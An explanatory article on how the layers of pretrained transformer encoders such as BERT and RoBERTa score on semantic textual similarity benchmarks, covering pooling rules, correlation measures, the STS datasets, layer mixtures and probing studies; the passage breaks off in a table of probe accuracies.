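# Which layers of a pretrained transformer encode sentence meaning best: middle and final layers compared on semantic similarity benchmarks

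## How a layer is scored on sentence similarity

A sentence embedding is a single vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, that represents a whole sentence. Sentences with similar meanings are expected to have vectors that point in similar directions, so software for search, clustering and duplicate detection compares the vectors instead of the sentences, which is faster. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) estimates that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences takes about 65 hours when the language model BERT has to process every pair together, and about five seconds when each sentence has its own embedding.

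Most sentence embeddings now come from transformers, neural networks such as BERT, GPT and Llama. A pretrained transformer, which has learned only from raw text, computes a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer, rather than a single vector per sentence. A model with a dozen layers therefore offers at least a dozen candidate embeddings for the same sentence. The common practice was to average the last layer's vectors, but Reimers and Gurevych found that this often gave worse embeddings than averaging GloVe vectors, an older kind of word vector that ignores context. To find out whether an earlier layer works better, researchers usually compare each layer's embeddings with people's judgements of how similar two sentences are.

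### Hidden states and layer numbers

A transformer splits a sentence into tokens and looks up a stored vector for each one. In BERT-base, the smaller of the two standard BERT models, each vector has 768 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, 12 in BERT-base and 24 in BERT-large. In each block, an attention step mixes information from other tokens' vectors into each token's vector, and then a small feed-forward network transforms each vector separately. The block adds each step's output to that step's input, so a vector changes by increments and keeps the same number of entries throughout.

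A token's hidden state at layer $l$ is its vector after block $l$. Layer 0 is the input vectors, before any block has acted on them, and layer 12 is the final layer of BERT-base. *LinguaMap* (2026), a study of multilingual language models, also numbers layers from 0 for the embedding layer. Some papers instead count blocks from zero, which makes the top of BERT-base "layer 11", so the numbers two papers give for the same layer can differ by one. The prediction head above the final layer, which converts hidden states into word probabilities, does not count as a layer. Models of different sizes can be compared by relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 6 of BERT-base and layer 16 of a 32-block model both have a relative depth of 0.5.

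BERT is an encoder, so attention runs in both directions and every token can take in information from the whole sentence. It was pretrained to fill in hidden words from the context on either side and to predict, from a special [CLS] token at the start of the input, whether one passage followed another. GPT and Llama are decoders, which generate text from left to right. They are pretrained to predict the next token, so a token's vector can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Because only the last token can draw on the whole sentence, the choice of how to combine token vectors needs more care in a decoder than in BERT.

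### From hidden states to a score

Carlsson, Gogoulou and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Re-tuning with Contrastive Tension*, used the simplest form of the standard procedure. They passed each sentence of a pair through the model, averaged the hidden states of one layer into one vector per sentence, and computed the cosine between the two vectors. They did this for all 1,379 pairs in the test set of the STS Benchmark (STS-B), a collection of sentence pairs with human similarity scores, and correlated the cosines with those scores. They repeated this for each layer. One pass through the network produces the hidden states of all layers, so a whole layer curve, the score plotted against the layer, takes little more computation than a single score.

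The averaging step goes by the name of mean pooling. For a sentence of $n$ tokens with hidden states $h_1^{(l)}, \dots, h_n^{(l)}$ at layer $l$, the embedding is

$$s^{(l)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{(l)}$$

Averaging a sentence's token vectors ignores their order. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius (2025) point out in *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* that the averaged static word vectors of "dog chased human" and "human chased dog" are identical. Layer 0 comes close to that case. In higher layers, attention has already mixed information about the other words into each hidden state, so the average can preserve some information about who chased whom.

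The main alternative to mean pooling in BERT is to use only the hidden state of the [CLS] token. Using BERT's output layer, Reimers and Gurevych got an average score of 54.81 over seven similarity datasets with the mean and 29.19 with [CLS]. On STS-B, the scores were 46.35 and 16.50. A third rule, max pooling, keeps the largest value in each position of the vectors. *Exploring Dowker Homology for Sentence Similarity* (2026) compared it with mean pooling at every hidden layer of ten models, on 256 pairs from the STS-B test set. Max pooling scored higher on average across layers, but mean pooling reached the highest single score in the models further trained for sentence embedding. A layer's score therefore depends on the pooling rule, and changing the rule can change the shape of the curve across layers.

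In decoders, the sentence vector is usually either the mean of the token vectors or the last token's vector. Researchers have also devised methods to work around the fact that each token can attend only to earlier ones. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026), which proposes replacing hidden states with another internal vector, uses several of these methods as baselines. One gives the model the sentence twice and averages only the second copy, whose early tokens can draw on the late tokens of the first. Another, PromptEOL, puts the sentence in a prompt ending "means in one word:" and takes the hidden state at the end, just before the model would produce a summary word.

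With two sentence vectors $u$ and $v$ in hand, the similarity is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

which runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the directions of the vectors, whatever their lengths. Reimers and Gurevych tried Manhattan and Euclidean distance as well and got roughly the same results.

What remains is to compare a column of cosines with a column of human scores. Spearman correlation does this by rank. As *S-SimCSE* (2021), a paper on training sentence embeddings, sets it out, one converts both columns to ranks and correlates the ranks; the result lies between −1 and 1, and papers report it times 100. Where no two values tie, with $d_i$ the difference between the two ranks of pair $i$ and $n$ now the number of pairs, it comes to

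$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Take five sentence pairs and two layers, with invented numbers:

| Pair | Human score | Cosine at layer A (rank) | Cosine at layer B (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | .95 (1) | .80 (1) |
| 2 | 3.8 | .93 (2) | .35 (3) |
| 3 | 2.5 | .90 (4) | .50 (2) |
| 4 | 1.2 | .91 (3) | .10 (5) |
| 5 | 0.0 | .88 (5) | .20 (4) |

Layer A has one pair of neighbours in the wrong order, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.90$. Layer B has two such swaps, so the squares add up to 4 and $\rho = 0.80$. Layer A scores higher even though its cosines hardly differ and it gives .88 to two sentences that people rated completely unrelated. A program that flags duplicates at any cosine above .85 would accept all five pairs at layer A and none at layer B. The score doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on rank order.

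Real models can behave like Layer A. Carlsson and colleagues sorted the STS-B training pairs by human score and found that BERT gave high cosine similarities to all of them, even unrelated pairs, which is a symptom of anisotropy.

The competitions that produced the data originally ranked systems by Pearson correlation, which uses the values themselves. Agirre, Banea and colleagues (2014) defended this choice in *SemEval-2014 Task 10*, arguing that Pearson is more informative because Spearman discards the size of the differences. Reimers and Gurevych preferred Spearman, citing their earlier finding that Pearson was badly suited to the task, and most later work on embeddings reports Spearman. The choice often matters less for comparing layers than the dispute suggests. Like Spearman, Pearson is unaffected by a uniform shift or stretch of the cosines. In the example above, Pearson is about 0.93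 for layer A and 0.83 for layer B. On real data, Carlsson and colleagues got 47.91 by Pearson and 47.29 by Spearman for the final layer of BERT-base on STS-B.

### The sentence pairs and their human scores

Nearly all the data for semantic textual similarity (STS) come from a yearly competition that began in 2012. Two sentences drawn at random are almost never related, so a random sample would consist almost entirely of pairs with a similarity score of zero. In *SemEval-2012 Task 6*, Agirre, Cer and colleagues (2012) therefore used collections where some overlap was likely: news sentences from a Microsoft paraphrase corpus, one-line descriptions of short videos, machine translations paired with human reference translations, and dictionary glosses. From the news and video collections, they drew pairs in bands of string similarity, which measures how much two sentences overlap in their characters,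 to cover the range from unrelated to equivalent.

Five crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then rated each pair from 0 to 5, with a written definition for each score. A 5 means the sentences are completely equivalent, as with a bird bathing in the sink and "Birdie" washing itself in the water basin. A 4 means they differ in unimportant details, and a 3 means they differ in important ones. A 2 means they share some details but are not equivalent, as with "They flew out of the nest in groups" and "They flew into the nest together". A 1 means they share only a topic, as with a woman playing the violin and a young lady who enjoys the guitar. The organisers hid a pair they had rated themselves in every batch of five, and excluded workers whose ratings correlated with theirs below 0.5.

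Later rounds kept the scale but changed the texts and some of the procedure. In 2014, Agirre and colleagues measured how well each annotator's ratings correlated with the average of the others'. The correlations ranged from 58.6% on forum posts to 83.6% on image descriptions, which they treated as an upper bound for systems. For *SemEval-2016 Task 1*, Agirre, Banea and colleagues (2016) selected candidate pairs partly by shared words and partly by the cosine of summed word vectors, which brought in pairs that say similar things in different words. They used the median rating after removing unreliable annotators and aimed for equal numbers of pairs at each step of the scale. The table below gives the dataset sizes for 2012 to 2016, taken from their list of earlier data.

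| Dataset | Sentence pairs | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| STS 2012 | 5,250 (training and test) | news, video descriptions, glosses, machine translation |
| STS 2013 | 2,250 | headlines, glosses, machine translation |
| STS 2014 | 3,750 | headlines, glosses, forum posts, news summaries, image descriptions, tweets |
| STS 2015 | 3,000 | headlines, image descriptions, student and forum answers, statements of belief |
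| STS 2016 | 1,186 | headlines, plagiarised answers, corrected translations, forum questions and answers |
| STS-B | 8,628 | selection from 2012–2017: news, captions, forums |
| SICK-R | about 10,000 | pairs chosen for lexical, syntactic and semantic phenomena |

Most layer curves are computed on STS-B. Cer, Diab and colleagues (2017), in *SemEval-2017 Task 1*, built it from the English data of all the rounds and added 250 newly paired image captions, whose scores are the mean of five ratings. It has 5,749 training pairs, 1,500 development pairs and 1,379 test pairs. Of the test pairs, 500 come from news, 625 from captions and 254 from forums. Because STS-B reuses data from the yearly sets, it is not an independent check on them. Its 254 forum test pairs are the entire 2016 answer-to-answer set, so an average over "seven STS tasks" counts them twice. Cer and colleagues asked researchers to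 use the test set sparingly and only after fixing their model's design, so picking a best layer from a curve drawn on the test set goes against their advice.

SICK-R comes from the SICK dataset, which Marelli et al. (2014) made to test models that compose the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its words. They filled it with constructions that such models should handle. The R stands for relatedness, a looser notion than similarity. In an example from Cer and colleagues, "night" and "day" are highly related but not particularly similar. A layer can do better on one kind of judgement than the other, and the usual average over seven datasets combines both.

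Published scores for the same model on the same pairs do not always match. Each yearly set consists of several subsets, and *SimCSE* (2021), an influential paper on training sentence embeddings, distinguishes between computing one correlation over all pairs and averaging the correlations of the subsets. Two papers that both averaged BERT's final layer may show how much this choice matters. On STS 2012, Reimers and Gurevych, who pooled all pairs, report 38.78, while Carlsson and colleagues report 50.07. On STS-B, which has no subsets to combine, their scores are within a point of each other, at 46.35 and 47.29. Aggregation is a plausible reason for the gap on STS 2012, though the two groups may have differed in other details. The problem does not arise within one paper, so comparisons between layers are safest when they come from a single set of runs.

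The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) tests embeddings on other tasks as well as similarity. It has 56 datasets covering eight tasks and 112 languages, according to *Advances and Challenges in Semantic Textual Similarity* (Kumar, Upadhye and Piedy, 2026). *LLM-based Embeddings* lists the main measures: Spearman correlation for STS, accuracy for classification, V-measure (how well the clusters match known categories) for clustering, NDCG@10 (how high the relevant documents rank in the first ten results) for retrieval, and mean average precision for reranking. The layer with the best MTEB average can differ from the layer with the best STS score, since retrieval requires a short query to land near a long document and classification may depend on tone or topic alone.

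### Cosine, probe and fine-tuning

The procedure described so far tests whether the raw cosines at a layer rank sentence pairs as people would. Papers also report "by layer" results from two other experiments, and the three experiments can give conflicting results.

One way to score a layer is to train a probe, a small classifier or regression model that takes the frozen hidden states as input. According to Reimers and Gurevych, the widely used toolkit SentEval fits a logistic regression on the sentence embeddings for each of its classification tasks and measures accuracy on held-out examples. A probe can succeed where the cosine fails because it learns which entries of the vector to use, whereas the cosine depends most on the largest entries. For example, embeddings might have two entries, where the first is 10 for short sentences and −10 for long ones, and the second is 1 for music and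 −1 for sport. A short sentence about music and a short one about sport then have a cosine of 99/101, or 0.98, while a short and a long sentence about music have a cosine of −0.98. The cosine mostly reflects length here, but a probe trained to classify topic would use the second entry to separate music from sport without error.

*SimCSE* notes that SentEval by default trains a linear regressor on frozen embeddings for STS-B and SICK-R, using their training sets, while most papers on sentence embeddings use cosine similarity without training a regressor. A reader comparing two STS-B scores for the same frozen layer therefore needs to know which method produced each score.

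The other experiment cuts the network after layer $l$, discards the blocks above and fine-tunes the weights that remain. Fine-tuning can raise scores substantially even without the cut. Carlsson and colleagues trained the full BERT-base on STS-B's own training set, a few thousand labelled pairs, and raised its score on the benchmark from 47.29 to 84.99. Reimers and Gurevych reached 84.67 in much the same way. Since so few pairs were enough, the pretrained network must already contain what a good sentence embedding needs, and the frozen final layer scores low because the cosines between its embeddings do not reflect it.

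Those runs trained all twelve blocks, so they do not show how well a six-block BERT would score after the same training. Cutting the model at each layer and fine-tuning what remains would produce a curve that needs careful interpretation, because each added block also adds trainable weights. If the score rose from layer 6 to layer 12, the cause could be more useful information in the upper layers or simply a larger network to train. Frozen layers avoid this problem because their weights do not change between measurements.

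## Scores layer by layer in pretrained encoders

Most claims that BERT's final layer makes poor sentence embeddings rest on the direct test, which freezes the weights, averages the token vectors, and compares the raw cosine similarities between sentences with human scores. Researchers who ran this test on encoders with no training beyond pretraining agree that the final layer scores low, but agree less about what to use instead. On similarity tasks, the best single layers of BERT-base are near the input rather than in the middle, and averaging a few layers from both ends of the network beats the final layer by a wide margin.

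### The survey of 2021

Carlsson and colleagues plotted STS-B test scores by layer for six models common at the time: BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, ELECTRA, XLNet and the decoder GPT-2. They tested most of them in a base and a large size. The models were trained on different tasks. BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT predict hidden words. ALBERT is a compact relative of BERT that reuses the same block weights at every layer. ELECTRA labels each token as original or swapped, after a second network has swapped some of the words in the text. XLNet predicts words in a random order.

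The curves have no common shape, but most end low, and the worst scores are often in the layers closest to the output. RoBERTa-base is the only exception named in the survey. XLNet's final layer scores far below BERT's. ELECTRA and BERT have almost the same architecture but very different curves. Carlsson and colleagues conclude from this that the pretraining task strongly affects how well a layer's embeddings match human judgements. That inference is reasonable, though separate training runs differ in more than the task.

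On STS-B, BERT-large's final layer scores 47.00, about the same as BERT-base's 47.29. The final layer of DistilBERT, a six-layer model trained to imitate BERT-base, scores 56.77. Averaged over the yearly STS datasets from 2012 to 2016, the final-layer scores are 62.64 for DistilBERT, 57.24 for BERT-base and 53.56 for BERT-large. Carlsson and colleagues remark that the score falls as the model grows.

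The pattern does not extend far beyond these three models. *BERT Has More to Offer* (Hosseini, Munia and Khan, 2023) scored the final layers of both "uncased" BERT, which converts all text to lower case, and "cased" BERT, which keeps capitals. Over seven similarity datasets, the uncased model drops from 52.20 for base to 48.57 for large, but the cased model rises from 56.68 to 59.84. RoBERTa stays about level, at 53.24 and 52.89. The two versions of BERT-large are the same size and have the same pretraining task, yet their final layers score 11 points apart.

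The final layer also does better in some languages than in others. Carlsson and colleagues tested single-language BERT models on similarity data in the language each was pretrained on. The Spanish model scored 69.19 and the Russian one 65.75, against 45.21 for Arabic and 44.91 for Swedish. Some of this spread may come from the tests, since each language has its own sentence pairs. But scores also differ on the same English pairs, where multilingual BERT, pretrained on 104 languages, scored 55.97, almost nine points more than the English-only BERT-base. Low final-layer scores are common in these encoders, but they vary widely between models.

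### BERT-base from the first layer to the last

Stankevičius and Lukoševičius studied only BERT-base uncased, but in more detail. They scored its layers on eight similarity datasets, the usual seven and a newer one with 5,500 pairs rated for relatedness. They also used six tasks that involve clustering short texts by topic, and twelve classification tasks for which they trained a logistic regression on the frozen embeddings. The table gives the average scores with mean pooling.

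| Task | Final layer | Average of layers 1 and 12 | Shape of the layer curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity (Spearman) | 53.2 | 61.3 | highest in the first layers |
| Clustering (accuracy) | 50.6 | 57.0 | U-shaped, high at both ends |
| Classification (accuracy) | 79.0 | 79.9 | rises to a peak at layer 10 |

On semantic similarity, the network does best near its input, although the middle layers of a transformer are commonly said to be the best. That summary comes largely from other tasks. Carlsson and colleagues cite earlier work that found the most useful layers in the middle of BERT for identifying types of entities and relations, and in the middle of Image-GPT for classifying pictures. Both tasks involve training something on top of the hidden states, whereas the similarity score is the cosine between the vectors as they are. The classification row above, which also involves training,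 fits the summary better, with the same network peaking at a relative depth of 0.83.

The clustering algorithm also uses the vectors without training on labels, and it too scores well on the first layers. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius attribute the difference to the usual advantage of a trained classifier, which can use directions in which the embeddings vary little. The gains in the table fit this explanation, since adding layer 1 to layer 12 raises the similarity score by 8.1 points and the classification score by 0.9.

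Changing the input can move the best layer to the other end of the network. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius placed each sentence in a template from *PromptBERT*, a 2022 paper by Jiang and colleagues. The template is `This sentence: "[X]" means [MASK]`, where [X] is the sentence and [MASK] is a masked word for BERT to fill in. They used the hidden state of the masked word at layer 12 as the embedding. The similarity average rose from 53.2 to 63.4, with no change to the weights. A longer template with three masked words, which also asks what the sentence "is about", reached 70.4. They found it by trying templates by hand, so the figure may be slightly too high, but it is far above the 61.3 from layers 1 and 12.

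Layer 12 was the best layer for both of the templates tested at every layer. Part of the improvement comes from the masked words, whose layer 12 vectors BERT uses to predict a word that sums up the sentence. The other tokens improve as well. With one of the longer templates, the average of all tokens at layer 12 scored 62.3. Leaving out the masked words lowered the score to 58.7, still 5.5 points above the plain sentence. So BERT's final layer does contain vectors that rank sentence pairs well, and its low score comes from averaging the tokens of a sentence without a template.

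### How much the words alone explain

If the first layers score best, it is natural to compare them with layer 0, which has no context yet. The layer 0 score shows how far a benchmark can be solved by comparing vocabulary. A deeper layer's score is evidence that context helped only if it is higher than the layer 0 score.

Stankevičius and Lukoševičius built two baselines that leave out context in the same way. The first gives every token in BERT's vocabulary a vector of 768 random numbers and averages them over the sentence. Random vectors with that many entries are almost perpendicular to each other, so different words contribute next to nothing to the similarity. If two sentences of $n$ and $m$ different tokens have $k$ tokens in common, then

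$$\cos(u,v) \approx \frac{k}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

The baseline embedding only counts shared words. Two six-token sentences that share four tokens get a cosine of about 0.67, whatever the tokens mean, and "film" is no closer to "movie" than to "Tuesday".

The second baseline adds word meaning but still no context. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius ran BERT over Wikitext-103, a large collection of Wikipedia text, and averaged all the vectors each token received there, using layers 1 and 12. Each token then has the same vector in every sentence. BERT's layer 0 differs from both baselines because it holds the learned input vectors and also encodes each token's position.

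Over the eight similarity datasets, random vectors averaged 50.3 and fixed BERT vectors 56.4. The average of the hidden states from BERT's twelfth and final layer scored 53.2. It ranked sentence pairs only about three points better than the random vectors, and worse than the fixed vectors, which come from the same model but ignore context. The average of layers 1 and 12 scored highest, at 61.3, but random vectors reached 82% of that score and fixed vectors 92%.

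The next table shows the scores for BERT-base uncased by dataset. The final-layer scores in the first column come from Hosseini and colleagues, and the other three columns come from Stankevičius and Lukoševičius. The two groups drew their test pairs differently, so gaps of a point or two between the first column and the others mean little.

| Dataset | Final layer | Random token vectors | Fixed token vectors | Layers 1 and 12 |
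|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS 2012 | 31.08 | 34.7 | 48.5 | 45.1 |
| STS 2013 | 59.58 | 48.8 | 56.6 | 64.3 |
| STS 2014 | 47.39 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 54.6 |
| STS 2015 | 60.17 | 62.1 | 64.2 | 70.5 |
| STS 2016 | 63.04 | 55.5 | 56.4 | 67.9 |
| STS-B | 46.24 | 46.5 | 54.2 | 59.0 |
| SICK-R | 57.90 | 53.1 | 60.3 | 63.8 |

On STS-B, the
source of most published layer curves, random vectors do as well as the final layer. This holds whichever published final-layer score is used, since they differ by only about a point. The comparison is less certain on STS 2012, where published final-layer scores range from 31 to 50. On STS 2013 and STS 2016, the final layer scores well above word overlap. The 2016 result fits the organisers' effort to look beyond shared words.

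Both baselines improve when rare words count for more. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius weighted each token by its inverse document frequency, $\log(N/\mathrm{df}_t)$, where $N$ is the number of documents in a text collection and $\mathrm{df}_t$ is the number that contain token $t$. Words such as "the" therefore hardly affect the average. The score for random vectors rose from 50.3 to 66.4, and the score for the average of BERT's layers 1 and 12 rose from 61.3 to 69.2, which removed most of BERT's lead. On STS-B, the random vectors reached 69.8 and BERT reached 70.3. The weighting raised BERT's score about as much as averaging layers 1 and 12 instead of using layer 12 alone.

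A small difference between two layers is therefore weak evidence about where BERT represents the meaning of sentences. The final layer and the best simple average differ by about eight points, and ignoring common words can change the score of a method that uses no information about meaning by twice as much. However, Stankevičius and Lukoševičius found that the layer-by-layer curves kept their shape under the weighting and the other corrections they tried, so the advantage of early layers is not just an effect of common words.

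### Averaging several layers

Averaging the first and last layers was already standard by the time of these comparisons. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius trace the practice to a 2021 paper by Su and colleagues on whitening, a correction to the geometry of the embeddings. *WhiteningBERT*, by Huang and colleagues, added the second layer to the average in the same year. When Stankevičius and Lukoševičius compared layer combinations for BERT-base, the *WhiteningBERT* set of layers 1, 2 and 12 scored best on similarity. The best set for clustering also included layer 0.

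Hosseini and colleagues turned the choice of layers into a search. For a set of layers $D$, their embedding is the average of the mean-pooled vectors from the layers in it:

$$s^{(D)} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{l \in D} s^{(l)}$$

The study tested all 8,191 possible sets of layers in BERT-base, which has 13 layers counting layer 0. For the large models, it stopped at sets of eight layers because bigger sets had lowered the score. For each dataset, it picked the best set on 350 sentence pairs, tested it on the remaining pairs, and averaged the results over five random splits.

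The paper's abstract reports an improvement of "up to 25.75%" and 16.32% on average for BERT-large uncased. These figures are differences in correlation points, not relative gains. On STS 2012, the final layer scored 27.76 and the chosen set 53.51, a gain of 25.75 points, or 93%. The average over the seven datasets rose from 48.57 to 64.89, a gain of 16.32 points, or 34%. The percentages the abstract gives for classification tasks are relative reductions in the error rate.

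BERT-large uncased has the weakest final layer of the six pretrained models tested, so it had the most room to improve. The table shows averages over the seven datasets for all six models. Two more columns give the average of the last four layers and the result for a random set of layers.

| Model | Final layer | Last four layers | Random set | Chosen set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base uncased | 52.20 | 53.85 | 58.40 | 61.95 |
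| BERT-base cased | 56.68 | 56.00 | 59.85 | 62.81 |
| RoBERTa-base | 53.24 | 54.72 | 57.68 | 59.38 |
| BERT-large uncased | 48.57 | 52.28 | 60.24 | 64.89 |
| BERT-large cased | 59.84 | 58.26 | 62.46 | 66.13 |
| RoBERTa-large | 52.89 | 55.98 | 60.29 | 62.41 |

The random sets of layers beat the final layer in all six models and achieve between 42% and 78% of the gain from the full search. Much of the benefit therefore comes from using almost any mixture that includes layers below the top of the network. Averaging the last four layers does not provide the same benefit. It improves four of the models by a few points and makes the two cased BERTs slightly worse.

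In the last column, the larger model of each pair scores higher, including BERT-large uncased, whose final layer scores lower than that of BERT-base uncased. The gap between the cased and uncased versions of BERT-large shrinks from 11 points at the final layer to 1.24. The odd differences between models in the 2021 survey therefore seem to come mostly from their final layers.

Searching for the best set of layers improves little on simply averaging layers 1 and 12. On the same seven datasets, that fixed average, from Stankevičius and Lukoševičius, scores 60.7, and the best of 8,191 sets scores 61.95. Most of the difference comes from STS 2012. The small selection sample may be one reason the gain is small. At a correlation of around 0.6, a score from 350 pairs has a standard error of three to four points. Comparisons between sets are more precise because all sets are scored on the same pairs,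 but many sets will still be too close to tell apart, so which one scores highest is partly luck.

More complicated weighting can also lower scores. SBERT-WK, a 2020 method by Wang and Kuo, replaces the plain average with weights computed from how each word's vector changes between layers. It starts from Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT that Reimers and Gurevych trained further for sentence embeddings. When Carlsson and colleagues tested SBERT-WK on the datasets from 2012 to 2016, it raised the base model's score from 70.90 to 73.17 but lowered the large model's score from 73.20 to 56.79.

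### What "the best layer" means when a mixture wins

A mixture of layers can score higher than any single layer in it. Suppose that people rate three sentence pairs 4, 2 and 0. One layer gives them cosines of .8, .4 and .5, and another gives .5, .6 and .1. The first layer puts the last two pairs in the wrong order, and the second layer does the same with the first two, so each has a Spearman correlation of 0.5 with the ratings. Averaging the two layers' cosines gives .65, .50 and .30, which corrects both mistakes and raises the correlation to 1.

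Averaging vectors works in a similar way to averaging cosines. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the vectors of one sentence at two layers, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ those of another. The product of the summed vectors is

$$(u_1+u_2)\cdot(v_1+v_2) = u_1\cdot v_1 + u_2\cdot v_2 + u_1\cdot v_2 + u_2\cdot v_1$$

If all four vectors have length 1 and the two layers use unrelated directions, the last two terms are zero, and so is the overlap between $u_1$ and $u_2$. The cosine of the sums is then exactly the average of the two layers' cosines. In a real transformer, each block adds its output to its input, so the layers have much in common and the last two terms matter. A layer with much longer vectors also dominates the sum, so averaging layers with equal weights may give them very unequal influence.

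Hosseini and colleagues found that mixing layers raises scores in practice. They varied the number of layers in the mixture for BERT-base cased, RoBERTa-base and the base-size Sentence-BERT, and measured the score on STS 2016, STS-B and SICK-R. Going from one layer to two raised the score considerably in eight of the nine cases. Adding more layers helped up to a peak, which never came later than six layers, and then the score fell. RoBERTa-base, the exception in the 2021 survey, also gains from mixing. On STS-B, its final layer scores 55.13 and the chosen set of layers scores 60.17.

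They take the result as a sign that different layers hold different kinds of information, citing Jawahar and colleagues, who found surface, syntactic and semantic features at different depths of BERT. They argue that each dataset needs its own blend of layers. The layers may instead hold much the same information, each with its own distortions, some of which cancel when the layers are averaged. A mixture would win under either explanation, so the result does not show which is correct.

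Two other results at least partly favour the second account. Random sets did well, which would be surprising if each dataset needed a particular blend. Hosseini and colleagues also barred one layer at a time from the search, and the largest loss in any of the nine cases was 0.97 points. Barring layer 11 usually lowered the score a little, and barring layer 0 lowered it in more than half of the cases, while barring layer 4, 5 or 6 made no difference. This shows that no single layer holds something that the mixture cannot get elsewhere. The middle layers may still matter as a group, because when one was barred the search could still use its neighbours, which are likely to be similar.

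Mixing layers also helps much less when a classifier is trained on the vectors. On eight classification tasks, Hosseini and colleagues raised the average accuracy of BERT-base uncased from 80.57 with the final layer to 82.25 with a chosen set of layers. That is a gain of 1.7 points, compared with almost ten on similarity. The small gain suggests that the final layer already holds much of the information the other layers supply, but classification and similarity tasks test different things, so the comparison is not conclusive.

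The "best layer" of an encoder is the highest-scoring layer for one pooling method and one kind of test. It is useful to someone who has to choose a single layer, but it does not show where the network stores the meaning of a sentence, because vectors from elsewhere in the network improve on its score.

### Newer encoders

The models discussed so far date from 2018 to 2020. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to 25 models, including the newer encoders DeBERTa-v3 and ModernBERT, on 13 datasets. They used a trained probe at each layer, either linear or a small neural network, instead of raw cosines. The similarity datasets were STS-B and BIOSSES, a small set of biomedical sentence pairs.

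Their probes also usually score higher on an earlier layer than on the final one, though the gap is smaller than with cosine similarity. Across 383 combinations of encoder, dataset, pooling rule and probe, the final layer was the best in 23.5% and among the top three in 38.9%. The best layer beat it by 3.0 points on average, which slightly overstates the advantage because the best of a dozen noisy scores is partly due to luck. The best layer in the encoders had a median relative depth of 0.727, or about layer 9 of 12.

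That is much deeper than the early layers that did best on similarity for BERT-base. Most of the difference probably comes from the method, including the choice of probe. Carlsson and colleagues also trained a regressor on BERT-base's frozen final layer for STS-B, and the Pearson correlation rose from 47.91 with cosine similarity to 65.40. A trained readout can therefore recover much of what cosine similarity misses in the upper layers.

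Pooling is the other part of the explanation. For similarity, Batra and colleagues used the vector of the [CLS] token or of the last token, never the mean over tokens. At layer 0, the [CLS] vector is the same for every sentence because it is the same token in the same position. Attention adds information about the sentence block by block, so the [CLS] score must start at the bottom and rise. A mean over tokens already includes every word at layer 0. Among the encoders trained to fill in hidden words, only 3.1% of the similarity runs came within 0.01 of their best score in the first third of the network.

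The study reports that mean pooling peaks in the first third of the layers in 61.1% of runs, all of them on classification tasks. This early peak resembles the BERT-base result on similarity, but Stankevičius and Lukoševičius found that BERT-base peaks at layer 10 on classification. The mix of models may explain the disagreement, because the 61.1% figure includes models trained specifically for sentence embeddings, which peaked early under mean pooling in 91.7% of cases.

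Batra and colleagues tested a method for choosing a layer without labels on encoders including ModernBERT and DeBERTa. The method scores each layer mainly by how evenly its vectors spread over the available directions, with a mild preference for layers around four-fifths of the way up. The layers it picks beat the final layer by 1.2 points on average, or 40% of the possible gain. The gains were largest for DeBERTa, ModernBERT and one version of BERT-large. On DeBERTa-v3-large, a selected layer beat the final one by 5.11 points on average over sentiment, paraphrase and STS-B. The final layer is therefore still a weak choice in encoders newer than the original BERT, at least under trained probes.

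Batra and colleagues got a different result from Hosseini and colleagues when they tested mixtures of layers. They used labelled data to learn a weight for each layer's [CLS] vector. The learned mixture averaged 0.683 over 191 comparisons, below the final layer's 0.692 and well below the best single layer's 0.715. On the similarity tasks, it scored 0.620, against 0.657 for the single layer that their label-free method picked. The two results can be reconciled. Hosseini and colleagues' scores also fell once a mixture grew beyond six layers, and their gains came from small sets of mean-pooled vectors, where even layer 0 can add useful information. Batra and colleagues' mixture included every layer, and the [CLS] vectors from early layers hold almost no information about the sentence.

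## What linguistic probes find at each depth

The common view that transformers represent meaning in their middle or upper layers comes largely from three 2019 studies, none of which measured sentence similarity. These studies used probes trained to predict grammatical and semantic properties from hidden states, and most of the probes did best between the middle of BERT and a few layers below the top. In BERT-base, however, raw cosine similarities match human similarity judgements best near the input. These results can both be right because probes and cosines use the same vectors differently.

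To compare layers, researchers train a separate classifier, called a probe, on each layer's frozen hidden states, using the same settings and the same labelled examples, such as sentences marked as past or present tense. They then measure how accurately each probe labels new sentences. If the probe on layer 8 is more accurate than the one on layer 3, the property is easier for that kind of classifier to learn from layer 8's vectors. A probe can score well just by recognising words that mostly occur in past-tense sentences, so careful researchers compare the results with a baseline such as layer 0 or an untrained copy of the network.

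### Ten tasks on BERT-base

*What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* (Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, 2019) probes the [CLS] vector at each layer of BERT-base uncased, using ten sentence-level tasks from Conneau et al. (2018). The tasks fall into three groups, and the table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Group | What the probe predicts | Layer 1 | Best layer | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
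| Surface | sentence length | 93.9 | 96.2 (layer 3) | 69.5 |
| Surface | presence of particular words | 24.9 | 69.8 (layer 4) | 49.1 |
| Syntactic | depth of the syntax tree | 35.9 | 41.3 (layer 6) | 34.7 |
| Syntactic | sequence of top-level phrases | 63.6 | 84.1 (layer 7) | 76.5 |
| Syntactic | disturbed word order | 50.3 | 87.0 (layer 9) | 86.4 |
| Semantic | tense | 82.2 | 90.0 (layer 9) | 89.5 |
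| Semantic | singular or plural subject | 77.6 | 88.1 (layer 6) | 84.0 |
| Semantic | singular or plural object | 76.7 | 82.2 (layer 7) | 78.7 |
| Semantic | random replacement of a noun or verb | 49.9 | 65.2 (layer 12) | 65.2 |
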